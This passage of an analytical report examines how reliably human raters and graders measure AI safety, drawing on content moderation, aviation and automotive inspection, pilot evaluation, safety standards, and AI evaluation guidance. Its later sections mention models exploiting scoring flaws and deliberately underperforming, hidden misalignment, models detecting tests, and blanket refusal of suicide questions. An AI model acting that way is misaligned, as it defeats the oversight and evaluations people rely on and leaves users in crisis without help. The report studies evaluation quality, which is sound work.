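The weighting corrects for the oversampling, so the estimate is right on average. Its standard deviation for one day is 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Averaging over the quarter's 91 days divides the standard deviation by √91, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.011 points. YouTube's published rate for early 2021 was 0.18%, with a margin of ±0.01 points.

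That margin covers only sampling error. If reviewers wrongly flagged one in 1,000 acceptable videos, the estimate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the margin. Correcting the estimate would require knowing how often the reviewers are wrong.

Meta's *Prevalence metric* acknowledges that labeling mistakes could affect its estimates, but the 95% range it publishes reflects sampling uncertainty. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. If the true rate stayed the same and the new labels were right, the old labels had missed about a third of the violations, and the true rate was above the old 95% range. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave a similar explanation for a rise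 in violent content on Facebook.

In March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. The next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited the drop to using language models to find more violations. It may well be right, but when a company changes its enforcement and its measurement at about the same time, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the result. A chatbot developer that changes its raters or automated grader between two versions of a model has the same problem. The simplest solution is to have the new raters also label a sample from the earlier period.

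### What outside assessors checked

Outside assessors have mostly approved of these methods, but they left open whether the human labels were correct. Barnett, a statistician at MIT whose review Google commissioned and paid for, called YouTube's approach "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound." He thought that reviewer errors were unlikely to be common, because reviewers can consult experienced colleagues and YouTube audits their work. But he did not evaluate the quality of their reviews and had no access to the underlying data. (His conclusion gives the violation rate as about 0.01%, which is the margin of error. His own table has 0.18%.)

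Facebook's advisory group found that prevalence was a reasonable measure. It also found that Facebook's audit of its reviewers was well designed, "if executed as described" (Plumb, 2019, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*). Facebook had not asked the group to audit the labeling itself.

The accounting firm EY later examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded, in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), that Meta had fairly stated them according to its specified criteria. EY added that other acceptable measurement techniques could give materially different results. The opinion is useful assurance that Meta calculated the figures as it said it did, but correctly calculated figures can still rest on labels that miss a third of violations.

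YouTube's violative view rate also depends on YouTube's own rulings, so it may fall if YouTube judges fewer videos to be violations (Wakabayashi, 2021, *YouTube discloses new violative view rate metric*, *The New York Times*). A developer could likewise lower its unsafe rate by relaxing its safety policy, without changing the model.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals are evidence from outside the audit, since users choose which decisions to contest. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

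Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 60 of the wrongly treated users appeal and win, while 140 of the others appeal and lose, the reversal rate is 30% but the true error rate is 10%. The independent bodies receive an even more selective group of cases. Davies (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe received just over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, which is the largest figure available for any of these bodies but small compared with the platforms' totals.

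Reversals are more useful as a minimum for the number of wrong removals. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform makes a million removals, aims for at most 3% to be wrong, and reverses 47,000 on appeal. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however unrepresentative the people who appealed. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or depend on new evidence, but the error rate would still be above 3% unless these made up more than 36% of reversals. Similarly, user reports that lead to a removal set a minimum for how much the platform had missed.

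A low reversal count proves much less than a high one, because users may not know how to appeal, or the platform may reject valid appeals. Comparing reversals with the platform's latest audit instead of a target doesn't solve this. If moderation gets worse and the audit correctly records the decline, reversals will still be consistent with the audit, so the comparison won't reveal the decline.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a maximum error rate in advance, for a defined type of content and period, and set it independently of complaints. Because a platform could choose a very lenient maximum, they suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally. A chatbot developer could do the same by stating the highest rate of unsafe answers it would accept before collecting any ratings, then continuously auditing samples of conversations. It would have to rely on audits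 more than platforms do, because someone whose post is removed has a reason to appeal, while a user who gets a dangerous but reassuring answer may never realize that anything went wrong.

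## What must human inspectors show in safety-critical industries?

Industries that depend on human inspectors mostly test them on cases with known answers, as an AI developer could do with human raters. They measure how many real faults an inspector finds and how often the inspector reports a fault that isn't there. Agreement between inspectors matters less, because two inspectors who both miss a crack still agree.

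### Crack inspection in aviation

Metal parts in aircraft engines crack under repeated stress, and inspectors look for the cracks with fluorescent dye, electric currents, magnetic particles or ultrasound. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is a handbook on measuring how well they find them. It is only guidance, so contractors don't have to comply even if someone cites it as a requirement. It defines the goal as determining "the largest crack the system can miss," rather than the smallest one an inspector can find.

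The test has four steps:

1. The organizers prepare specimens that resemble real parts and contain cracks of known size. If inspectors only report whether they see a crack, the specimens need at least 60 cracked sites, and 120 give a noticeably more precise result. They also need at least three times as many uncracked sites.
2. Inspectors chosen at random from everyone eligible examine the specimens at their usual workplace, with their usual procedure. They don't know which specimens are cracked. Testing only the best inspector is unacceptable.
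3. An analyst fits a curve that gives the probability of detection for each crack size.
4. The analyst finds the size at which this probability reaches 90%, called *a*<sub>90</sub>, and then raises it to allow for sampling error. The result is *a*<sub>90/95</sub>, which would be above the true *a*<sub>90</sub> in 95% of similar experiments.

For hit-or-miss results, a common form of the curve for cracks of size *a* is

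POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*a*)</sup>)

Suppose the fit gives *b*<sub>0</sub> = −4 and *b*<sub>1</sub> = 4, with *a* in millimeters. Inspectors then find half of all 1 mm cracks, 90% of 1.55 mm cracks and 98% of 2 mm cracks. If the test used 60 cracks spread evenly between 0 and 2 mm, *a*<sub>90/95</sub> would be about 1.81 mm. With 120 cracks and the same curve, it would be about 1.74 mm. The same inspectors therefore look worse in a smaller test, so the contractor has a reason to run a larger one.

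Engineers use this size as the limit of what an inspection can guarantee. They assume a crack that big is still in the part, calculate how long it would take to become dangerous, and schedule the next inspection well before then. Weaker inspectors may still pass the test, but the airline or air force then has to inspect more often or retire parts sooner. None of the cut-offs for kappa is tied to consequences in this way.

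If all the cracks are the same size, an inspector who detects only 90% of them has a 4.7% chance (0.9<sup>29</sup>) of finding 29 out of 29. A perfect score on 29 cracks therefore shows at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. If the inspector misses one, the test needs 46 cracks to show the same.

An inspector could find every crack by rejecting every part, so the test also counts false alarms. The Department of Defense recommends at least 100 uncracked sites to show a false-alarm rate below 1%, and at least 1,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. These minimums are weak, because an inspector who raises no false alarms on 100 sites could still have a true rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

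Several of the handbook's other precautions would apply to AI raters:

- Inspectors must not get to know the specimens, because recognizing a crack from last time isn't the same as finding it.
- Artificial cracks must behave like real ones, or the test may be "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy."
- Nobody should tune the procedure to get a high score in the test.
- If the procedure changes afterwards, the contractor has to show the effect with another test. For dye inspections, even switching to another brand of the same class of dye calls for one.

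The handbook also warns against pooling results that don't belong together. In one example, an analyst combined data from four engine disks and got an *a*<sub>90/95</sub> of 132 thousandths of an inch (3.4 mm), but the average curve did not describe any of the disks. An average detection rate across easy and hard topics could mislead a chatbot developer in the same way.

Inspecting the same items repeatedly also doesn't enlarge the sample used to judge the rest. If five raters each read the same 100 responses, they provide better labels for those responses, but the sample size is still 100, not 500.

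The handbook also concludes that repeating an inspection of a part in service provides no more information about its condition. That seems too strong, because everyone in the example sees the apple's color correctly. A second inspector may well find a crack that the first missed through inattention, though probably not one that the dye failed to show.

Another weakness of the method is that it can use too few inspectors. The handbook mentions three as typical for electric-current tests, which is too few for the same reason that Jafari's panel of three psychiatrists was too small.

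It is also harder to apply to chatbots, because unsafe responses have no measurement as clear as crack length. The handbook requires a definition of size under which equally large cracks produce similar results. A developer could at least separate blatant failures from subtle ones and report the detection rate for each, but people would have to agree on which failures are subtle.

### Pass-or-fail inspection in car factories

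Car manufacturers give a similar test to workers who accept or reject parts by eye or with a simple gauge. The standard guide is *Measurement Systems Analysis* (AIAG, 2010), which a group from Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and their suppliers wrote for the Automotive Industry Action Group. Knop describes the guide's combination of kappa and error rates as the industry's most common way to evaluate visual inspection.

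In the manual's worked example, three appraisers each judge 50 parts three times, making 450 decisions. About a quarter of the parts are close to the smallest permitted size and another quarter are close to the largest, because that is where appraisers are most likely to make mistakes. A precise instrument determines which parts are really bad, or experts decide in advance if no instrument can measure the feature. According to Quality Training Portal's instructions for this kind of study, the organizers need to know which parts are bad without the appraisers knowing.

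The manual treats a kappa above 0.75 as good to excellent and one below 0.40 as poor. It also gives example limits for effectiveness, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Effectiveness is the share of parts that an appraiser judges correctly all three times. The miss rate is the share of decisions on bad parts in which the appraiser accepts the part, and the false-alarm rate is the share of decisions on good parts in which the appraiser rejects the part.

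| | Kappa with the correct answers | Effectiveness | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraiser A | 0.88 | 84% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Appraiser B | 0.92 | 90% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Appraiser C | 0.77 | 80% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| *Limit for "acceptable"* | *Above 0.75* | *At least 90%* | *At most 2%* | *At most 5%* |
| *Limit for "marginal"* | *None given* | *At least 80%* | *At most 5%* | *At most 10%* |

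All three appraisers pass on kappa, both against the correct answers and against one another (0.78 to 0.86), but they miss too many bad parts to meet even the marginal standard. A factory that checked only kappa would have approved all of them. The limits are also stricter for misses than for false alarms, whereas kappa gives no extra weight to misses.

AIAG gives little justification for the limits, which it calls heuristic and bases on people's beliefs about what will pass as acceptable. It says that the final criteria should depend on the risk to the customer, which is "a subject matter decision – not a statistical one." It also says that suppliers should use these methods only with the customer's consent. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of the customer is the user, who normally has no say in how many unsafe responses raters may miss.

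The example also has too few bad parts to show that an appraiser meets the miss-rate limits. Only 16 of the 50 parts are bad, so each appraiser makes 48 decisions about bad parts. An appraiser who got all 48 right could still have a true miss rate of up to 6% at 95% confidence, which is above the marginal limit. Even 6% is an underestimate, because it treats three looks at the same part as independent tests. To show a miss rate below 2%, an appraiser would need a perfect record on about 150 different bad parts.

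The results depend heavily on which parts the organizers choose. The appraisers made all their mistakes on 11 parts near the limits and none on the other 39. If the factory improved its process and then took an ordinary sample, the sample might contain no borderline parts, and all three appraisers would get perfect scores without having improved. The manual therefore recommends adding borderline parts deliberately. A developer who tests raters mainly on blatant violations will get similarly inflated scores.

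Most rejections can be wrong when bad parts are rare, just as when unsafe responses are rare. By the manual's calculation, if 0.27% of the factory's parts were bad, only about 11% of the parts that Appraiser B rejected would be bad. That might be acceptable if someone can cheaply recheck the rejected parts.

### Airline pilot evaluators

Evaluating pilots is closer to rating chatbot responses, because it partly concerns judgment and communication. Under the Advanced Qualification Program, US airlines can replace the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s standard training rules with their own FAA-approved program. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2005) made this option permanent. Evaluators grade a crew as it flies a realistic scenario in a simulator, such as an engine failure after takeoff.

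Airlines use the grades to decide whether pilots are qualified and to find weaknesses in their training. Flight recorders can measure some technical skills, but Johnson and Goldsmith argue in *A Guide to the Evaluation Aspects of Entering AQP* that only an expert observer can assess the crew's behavior and thinking. They conclude that the whole program depends on accurate evaluators, and that every participating airline needs to train and calibrate them.

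According to the FAA's *AC 120-54A* (2006), airlines must train evaluators in rater reliability when they first qualify, during their continuing training and when they switch from the traditional system. Its chapter on evaluators doesn't set a minimum level of agreement. It notes that airlines used many techniques and that the FAA was still researching which were acceptable.

The FAA's *Gold Standards Manual*, which the agency offers for reference only, describes a one-day course:

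1. Expert evaluators have already graded videos of crews, discussed their reasons, consulted the regulations and the airline's procedures, and agreed on a reference grade for each item.
2. New evaluators learn the grading scales, then grade practice videos.
3. Staff calculate each person's deviation from the reference grades, where zero means perfect agreement.
4. The group discusses the items with the largest deviations and the reasons for the reference grades.
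5. Everyone grades another video, so that the airline can see whether they have improved.

The course also teaches evaluators to separate what the crew did from their own conclusions about it. For teamwork skills, the grade sheet has separate boxes for "not performed" and "missed observation." Evaluators tick the second when they were distracted, for example by the simulator's controls. Forms for rating AI models could include a similar option, so that a rater who skimmed a long conversation doesn't have to guess.

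Evaluators have to agree with one another so that a pilot's result doesn't depend on who happens to be grading. Xie, in *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation*, treats agreement with a reference as equally important, since a group of evaluators could all be too lenient. *Pilot Instructor Rater Training* lists five measures that airlines use in this training:

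- **Congruency:** whether evaluators use each grade about equally often.
- **Consistency:** whether they put performances in the same order.
- **Agreement:** whether they give the same grade to the same item.
- **Sensitivity:** whether their grades follow real differences in performance.
- **Systematic differences:** whether some evaluators are harsher than others.

Jafari's Psychiatrist C, who gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries, would have stood out on congruency before anyone calculated an ICC.

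A study at Delta Air Lines shows how much experienced evaluators can disagree before calibration. In *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues showed 28 evaluators a 25-minute video of a crew in a simulator. The evaluators recorded whether the crew had performed each of 29 actions. According to the people who wrote the grade sheet, the crew performed 23 and omitted six.

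The evaluators matched these reference answers 79.6% of the time on average, with individual scores from 52% to 97%. Someone who ticked all 29 actions without watching the video would have scored 79.3%. The evaluators' chance-corrected agreement with the reference (kappa) was about 0.45. The average correlation between two evaluators was 0.38.

Evaluators missed 17% of the actions the crew performed, but gave credit for 32% of the ones it omitted. Goldsmith and colleagues suggest that evaluators were used to writing something down only when a crew fell below standard, which may have made them too generous.

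Evaluators with more flying hours or more months in the job scored about the same as the rest. The viewing conditions don't explain the low scores, because they were better than in a real session, where the evaluators would also have had to operate the simulator.

These results may not be typical of the program, because the evaluators were using a new grade sheet for the first time, some were confused by its two-point scale, and the study used only one video. Some of the items were also probably badly worded. Only 36% of the evaluators, all of them experienced, matched the reference answer on whether the crew followed the procedures for abandoning a landing with one engine out, so the question may have been flawed or the reference answer wrong.

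But confusion about the form explains only part of the disagreement. Evaluators also gave each part of the flight an overall grade on a four-point scale they already knew. For the part with the engine failure, these grades ran from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 4 (above average). Each evaluator's grades largely fitted the actions that evaluator had recorded, so they seem to have disagreed about what they saw.

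Goldsmith and colleagues considered the correlations too low but did not say what figure would have been high enough. They planned to rewrite the unclear items and hold more calibration sessions, which is a sensible response to poor agreement. An airline would then need to test the evaluators on new videos to tell whether they had become better at judging crews or had only learned the answers to the old ones.

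### Safety integrity levels and independent checks

Developers sometimes borrow the language of engineering standards for AI, but the best-known standards don't specify how well human raters must agree. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for dangerous failures in systems such as an automatic valve that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. A dangerous failure occurs if the valve stays open when it should close. Closing when nothing is wrong doesn't count towards the target, because it stops production but hurts nobody.

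Engineers first estimate how much a safety function has to reduce the risk, then assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
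| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

The numbers work best for random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can estimate from records of how often components break. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so the standard recommends development and testing techniques for it that become more demanding at higher levels. A panel of raters can't be called "SIL 1" just because it misses only 5% of unsafe responses, since the level also depends on how the whole system was built and checked.

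The standard requires the people who assess safety to be more independent of the project at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). An independent person can be enough for SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an independent organization.

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, also relies on independent checking. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst result of a failure, from Level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, such as showing that tests exercise every decision in the code. For 30 of them, a tool or someone other than the author of the work must do the verification. Level D has 26 objectives and requires independence for only two.

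DO-178C doesn't set a permitted failure rate for software. The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from separate guidance and applies to aircraft systems as a whole. A standard like DO-178C for chatbots might prevent clinicians from grading a model trained on ideal responses they had written, but it wouldn't set how often two clinicians had to agree.

### Failures too rare to test for

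The standards rely on evidence about development partly because testing can't demonstrate the lowest failure rates. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a failure-free test has to be long enough to make this chance at most 5%:

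*t* ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years, but a single failure would make the test longer. If engineers fix the fault and continue testing, they are testing a different program, so the earlier hours no longer count in full.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that, without other evidence, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without a failure. A year of perfect operation is therefore weak evidence that the next ten years will be perfect. Other evidence can help, such as a proof that part of the program is correct or the record of earlier products. But a test of realistic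 length can't make someone confident of a failure rate as low as one per billion hours unless they already had most of that confidence before the test.

Both papers argue against claiming a failure rate that nobody has measured, but neither shows that such reliable software can't exist. Their argument is much weaker for ordinary failure rates. The same formula applies to separate responses, so about 3,000 tests without a failure would support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses fail, provided that the tests resemble real use. A claim of fewer than 1 in a million would need about three million tests. A chatbot can easily produce that many responses, but people can't realistically read them all.

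Combining several imperfect safeguards can make a system more reliable, but the benefit is much smaller if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose two programs written by separate teams each fail on 1 in 100,000 inputs, and the system fails only when both do. If their failures are independent, the system will fail on 1 in 10 billion inputs. But if just 1% of the inputs that make one program fail also make the other fail, the system will fail on 1 in 10 million, a thousand times as often.

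In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran a million tests on each of 27 programs that students had written from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Different students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Butler and Finelli add that measuring the overlap precisely enough to support a claim about extremely rare failures would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

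Adding raters runs into the same difficulty when they all find the same responses hard to judge. Raters also make the testing problem worse because they can miss failures, whereas Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that the tester notices every one. A program crash is easy to notice, but a dangerous reply to a suicidal user may read well, so 3,000 responses with no reported failures may include failures that every rater passed.

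## Has a rater standard been proposed for frontier models?

No published standard for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, appears to set a minimum level of agreement between human raters. The closest is STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that gives developers credit for publishing an agreement figure, however low. Other documents offer only advice or general requirements, and much of the advice is about checking automated graders. Several of these documents also don't cover claims about how a model tends to behave, which are the claims human feedback usually supports.

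### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 things that developers should report about tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A developer's report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each item. These four items bear most directly on rater reliability:

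| Item | For half a point, the developer reports | For a full point, the developer also reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who the graders were | Their qualifications and affiliations | Their number and how the developer recruited them |
| How they graded | The instructions, and whether grading was blinded | How many people graded each response and how they settled disagreements |
| How well they agreed | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, such as kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or a Spearman correlation |
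| Whether anyone checked an automated grader | Whether the developer compared it with human experts, another automated grader or nothing | An agreement statistic, or a brief explanation of why there was no check |

Under STREAM, a developer who reports an alpha of 0.10 gets the full point for agreement, while one who writes only that agreement was high gets half a point. STREAM doesn't define "high," and the usual scales have different cutoffs for it.

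This leniency is deliberate, because STREAM covers how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can comply even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as readers get enough information to notice. They also warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe.

Disclosure alone would still be an improvement, and Jafari and colleagues have called for developers to disclose rater reliability too. OpenAI's October 2025 comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o is outside STREAM's scope, but it shows what the STREAM items would add. OpenAI published an agreement figure, which many developers don't. But it didn't say whether its clinicians were blinded, so it would get no credit for the item on how they graded.

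Some of the statistics STREAM accepts are too weak for a safety claim. A Spearman correlation measures how closely two graders agree on the order of responses. If one grader scores every response two points higher than the other does, the correlation is still a perfect 1. A Spearman correlation may be good enough for ranking models, but not for a claim about how many responses fall below a fixed standard.

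STREAM's sample text for developers also includes a practice that could hide unsafe responses. In this invented report, three people grade each answer, discuss any they score differently, and drop the 7% they still can't agree on. If a developer did this with 1,000 chatbot responses, dropped 70 and found 19 unsafe ones among the other 930, it would report an unsafe rate of 2%, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.9% to 8.9%. The sample text does disclose the 7%, so readers could work out this range.

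STREAM is stricter about the model's score than about the graders. For full credit, a developer has to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. The sample report sets a cut-off of 60%, the score of science undergraduates, and registers it in advance with an outside organization. STREAM could extend this rule to graders by asking developers to state, before collecting any grades, the lowest agreement they would accept. Developers would still choose the number but could not lower it afterwards.

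### Government guidance

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which came out in July 2026, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate three properties:

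- **Internal validity:** the result reflects what the model did in the test, not a flaw in the test.
- **External validity:** the result carries over to real-world conditions.
- **Reproducibility:** someone who repeats the evaluation gets the same result.

Unreliable raters threaten the first and third properties. If a different panel of clinicians would have reached a different unsafe rate, the result isn't reproducible in any useful sense. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask a developer for evidence about its raters. But the requirement doesn't set a level of agreement, and a developer could read it narrowly, claiming reproducibility for an automated grader that gives the same wrong verdict every time.

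The July guidance comes from a ten-member network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, and was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. The network advises them to validate automated scoring "against human judgements on a representative sample", to check the grader for bias, and to use the same scoring criteria and graders for all the models they compare. This is sound advice, but it doesn't specify how closely the automated grader should agree with human raters.

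A representative sample is also a poor test of whether a grader catches rare failures. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 200 contains two unsafe responses on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. A grader that passed every response would agree with careful human raters on about 99% of the sample. The evaluator would need to add known unsafe responses, as the DSM-5 researchers did when they oversampled patients with rare disorders.

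The network's guidance mainly covers capability tests, which measure what a model can do. It explicitly excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, the interpretation of results, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. OpenAI's claim about undesired responses to users in crisis is about propensity, so the guidance wouldn't apply to that claim even if it included a threshold.

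The network builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge." NIST invited comments on this first public version until March 31, 2026, and had apparently not replaced it by July, when the network was still citing it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew NIST's attention to the reliability of AI agents, but not to that of the people who judge them.

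### NIST's pilot

NIST has also tried human ratings in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. NIST (2025) tested three kinds of chatbot: one meant to discuss TV series without spoilers, one to plan meals around dietary restrictions and one to plan trips without inventing facts. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. Some testers used the chatbots normally, while others tried to make them break their rules, and NIST also ran a fixed set of prompts.

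Seven annotators then produced 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. Four of the seven worked on the risk questions, and two worked on each of the other four categories. One risk question was whether the chatbot had broken its rules, either by releasing something prohibited or by withholding something permitted. NIST published two sets of answers:

| Answer | Non-calibrated labels | Calibrated labels |
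|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
| No answer, because of the reply to an earlier question | 223 | None listed |

Of the labels that gave a clear verdict, 29% of the non-calibrated ones recorded a violation, compared with 18% of the calibrated ones. This gap can't be attributed to calibration alone, because the calibrated set is less than half the size of the other and may cover different conversations or merge several labels into one. If both sets covered the same conversations, calibration would have lowered the measured violation rate by more than a third without any change to the chatbots.

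The violation rate also depends on how undecided labels are counted. Among the non-calibrated labels, it is 25% if the 111 "unable to determine" labels count as passes and 40% if they count as violations. NIST deserves credit for publishing both sets and the undecided labels, because if a developer published only the 18%, readers would not know about this range.

The tables give label counts but no agreement coefficient, and the pilot tested methods rather than proposing a standard for raters. Its results suggest that a standard would need to specify not only a coefficient but also whether it is measured before or after calibration, and how to count raters who can't decide.

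### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside evaluators to state exactly what claim a test is meant to support and to publish evidence that the result is valid. Evaluators should check, for example, whether the model had seen the answers in training, exploited a flaw in the scoring, or deliberately underperformed. OpenAI doesn't ask for a figure on rater agreement. It also excludes claims about misalignment and propensity because, OpenAI says, evaluating them needs more work.

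Human judgment can still decide the outcome of the capability tests that the playbook does cover. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model is likely to fail at it. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. A natural addition would be how often two reviewers, working separately, disqualified the same successes.

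Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) is more relevant to claims based on human feedback because it deals with propensity. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that the model scored better on tests that someone built.

According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wants developers to define what they are measuring before they test, involve measurement specialists and subject experts, validate AI graders against human experts, and report statistical uncertainty. The recommendations Ryan describes include no minimum for agreement among the experts or between the experts and the graders.

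One of Anthropic's examples shows why a minimum level of rater agreement wouldn't be enough. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test that counts refusals, although refusing to engage with someone in crisis is itself a failure. Two raters would easily agree on whether the model refused, so their kappa would be close to 1 even though the test rewards the wrong behavior.

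Validating a grader against experts is also limited by how well the experts agree. In classical test theory, even a grader that perfectly matched the average opinion of all qualified experts would correlate with one expert at only √*r*, where *r* is the reliability of a single expert's scores. For Jafari's psychiatrists, whose pooled ICC was 0.269, that is about 0.52. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the maximum to about 0.72. A perfect grader would therefore fail a rule requiring a correlation of 0.80, and the developer might respond by tuning the grader to the quirks of its own panel. Any minimum for automated graders has to take the reliability of the human ratings into account.

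Developers increasingly base safety claims on evidence other than direct human ratings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests with defined criteria, monitoring of how models behave in training and real use, and AI agents that search for situations in which a model misbehaves. It doesn't mention panels of human raters. People still write the criteria and decide what counts as misbehavior, so their reliability matters, but its effect on the result is harder to see. A rater standard that covered only human-graded tests would miss most of this evidence.

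Outside evaluators may not fill the gap. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with them, but that there are doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. An outside evaluator who uses the developer's rubric and trained raters would also repeat many of the developer's errors.

### A low-risk claim that hardly depends on raters

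Some of the most important safety claims depend very little on human feedback. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment considers whether a model with harmful aims of its own could cause a catastrophe. It supports Anthropic's conclusion with eight claims, including these:

- Models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they can hide.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely.
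- Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

None of the eight is a rate that raters could measure by labeling responses. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behavior. Human feedback may have shaped the models and parts of that assessment, but raising the raters' kappa from 0.4 to 0.8 would do little to show whether a model is hiding something.

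METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

They questioned the report's methodology, but their best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the July 2026 models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, safety arguments will have to rely more on evidence about behavior as models become more capable.

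METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and used much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Whether they had crossed it also depends little on rater agreement.

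These claims do raise a similar measurement problem, because a clean result is reassuring only if the assessment would have caught a dangerous model. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers' reports suggest, partly because models can often tell that they are being tested. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerously misaligned, and an assessment never raises a false alarm. If it catches nine of the 10, 91 models pass and about 1% of them are dangerous. If it catches only five, 95 pass and about 5% are dangerous. The assessment's sensitivity matters here, just as raters' sensitivity matters when they look for unsafe responses.

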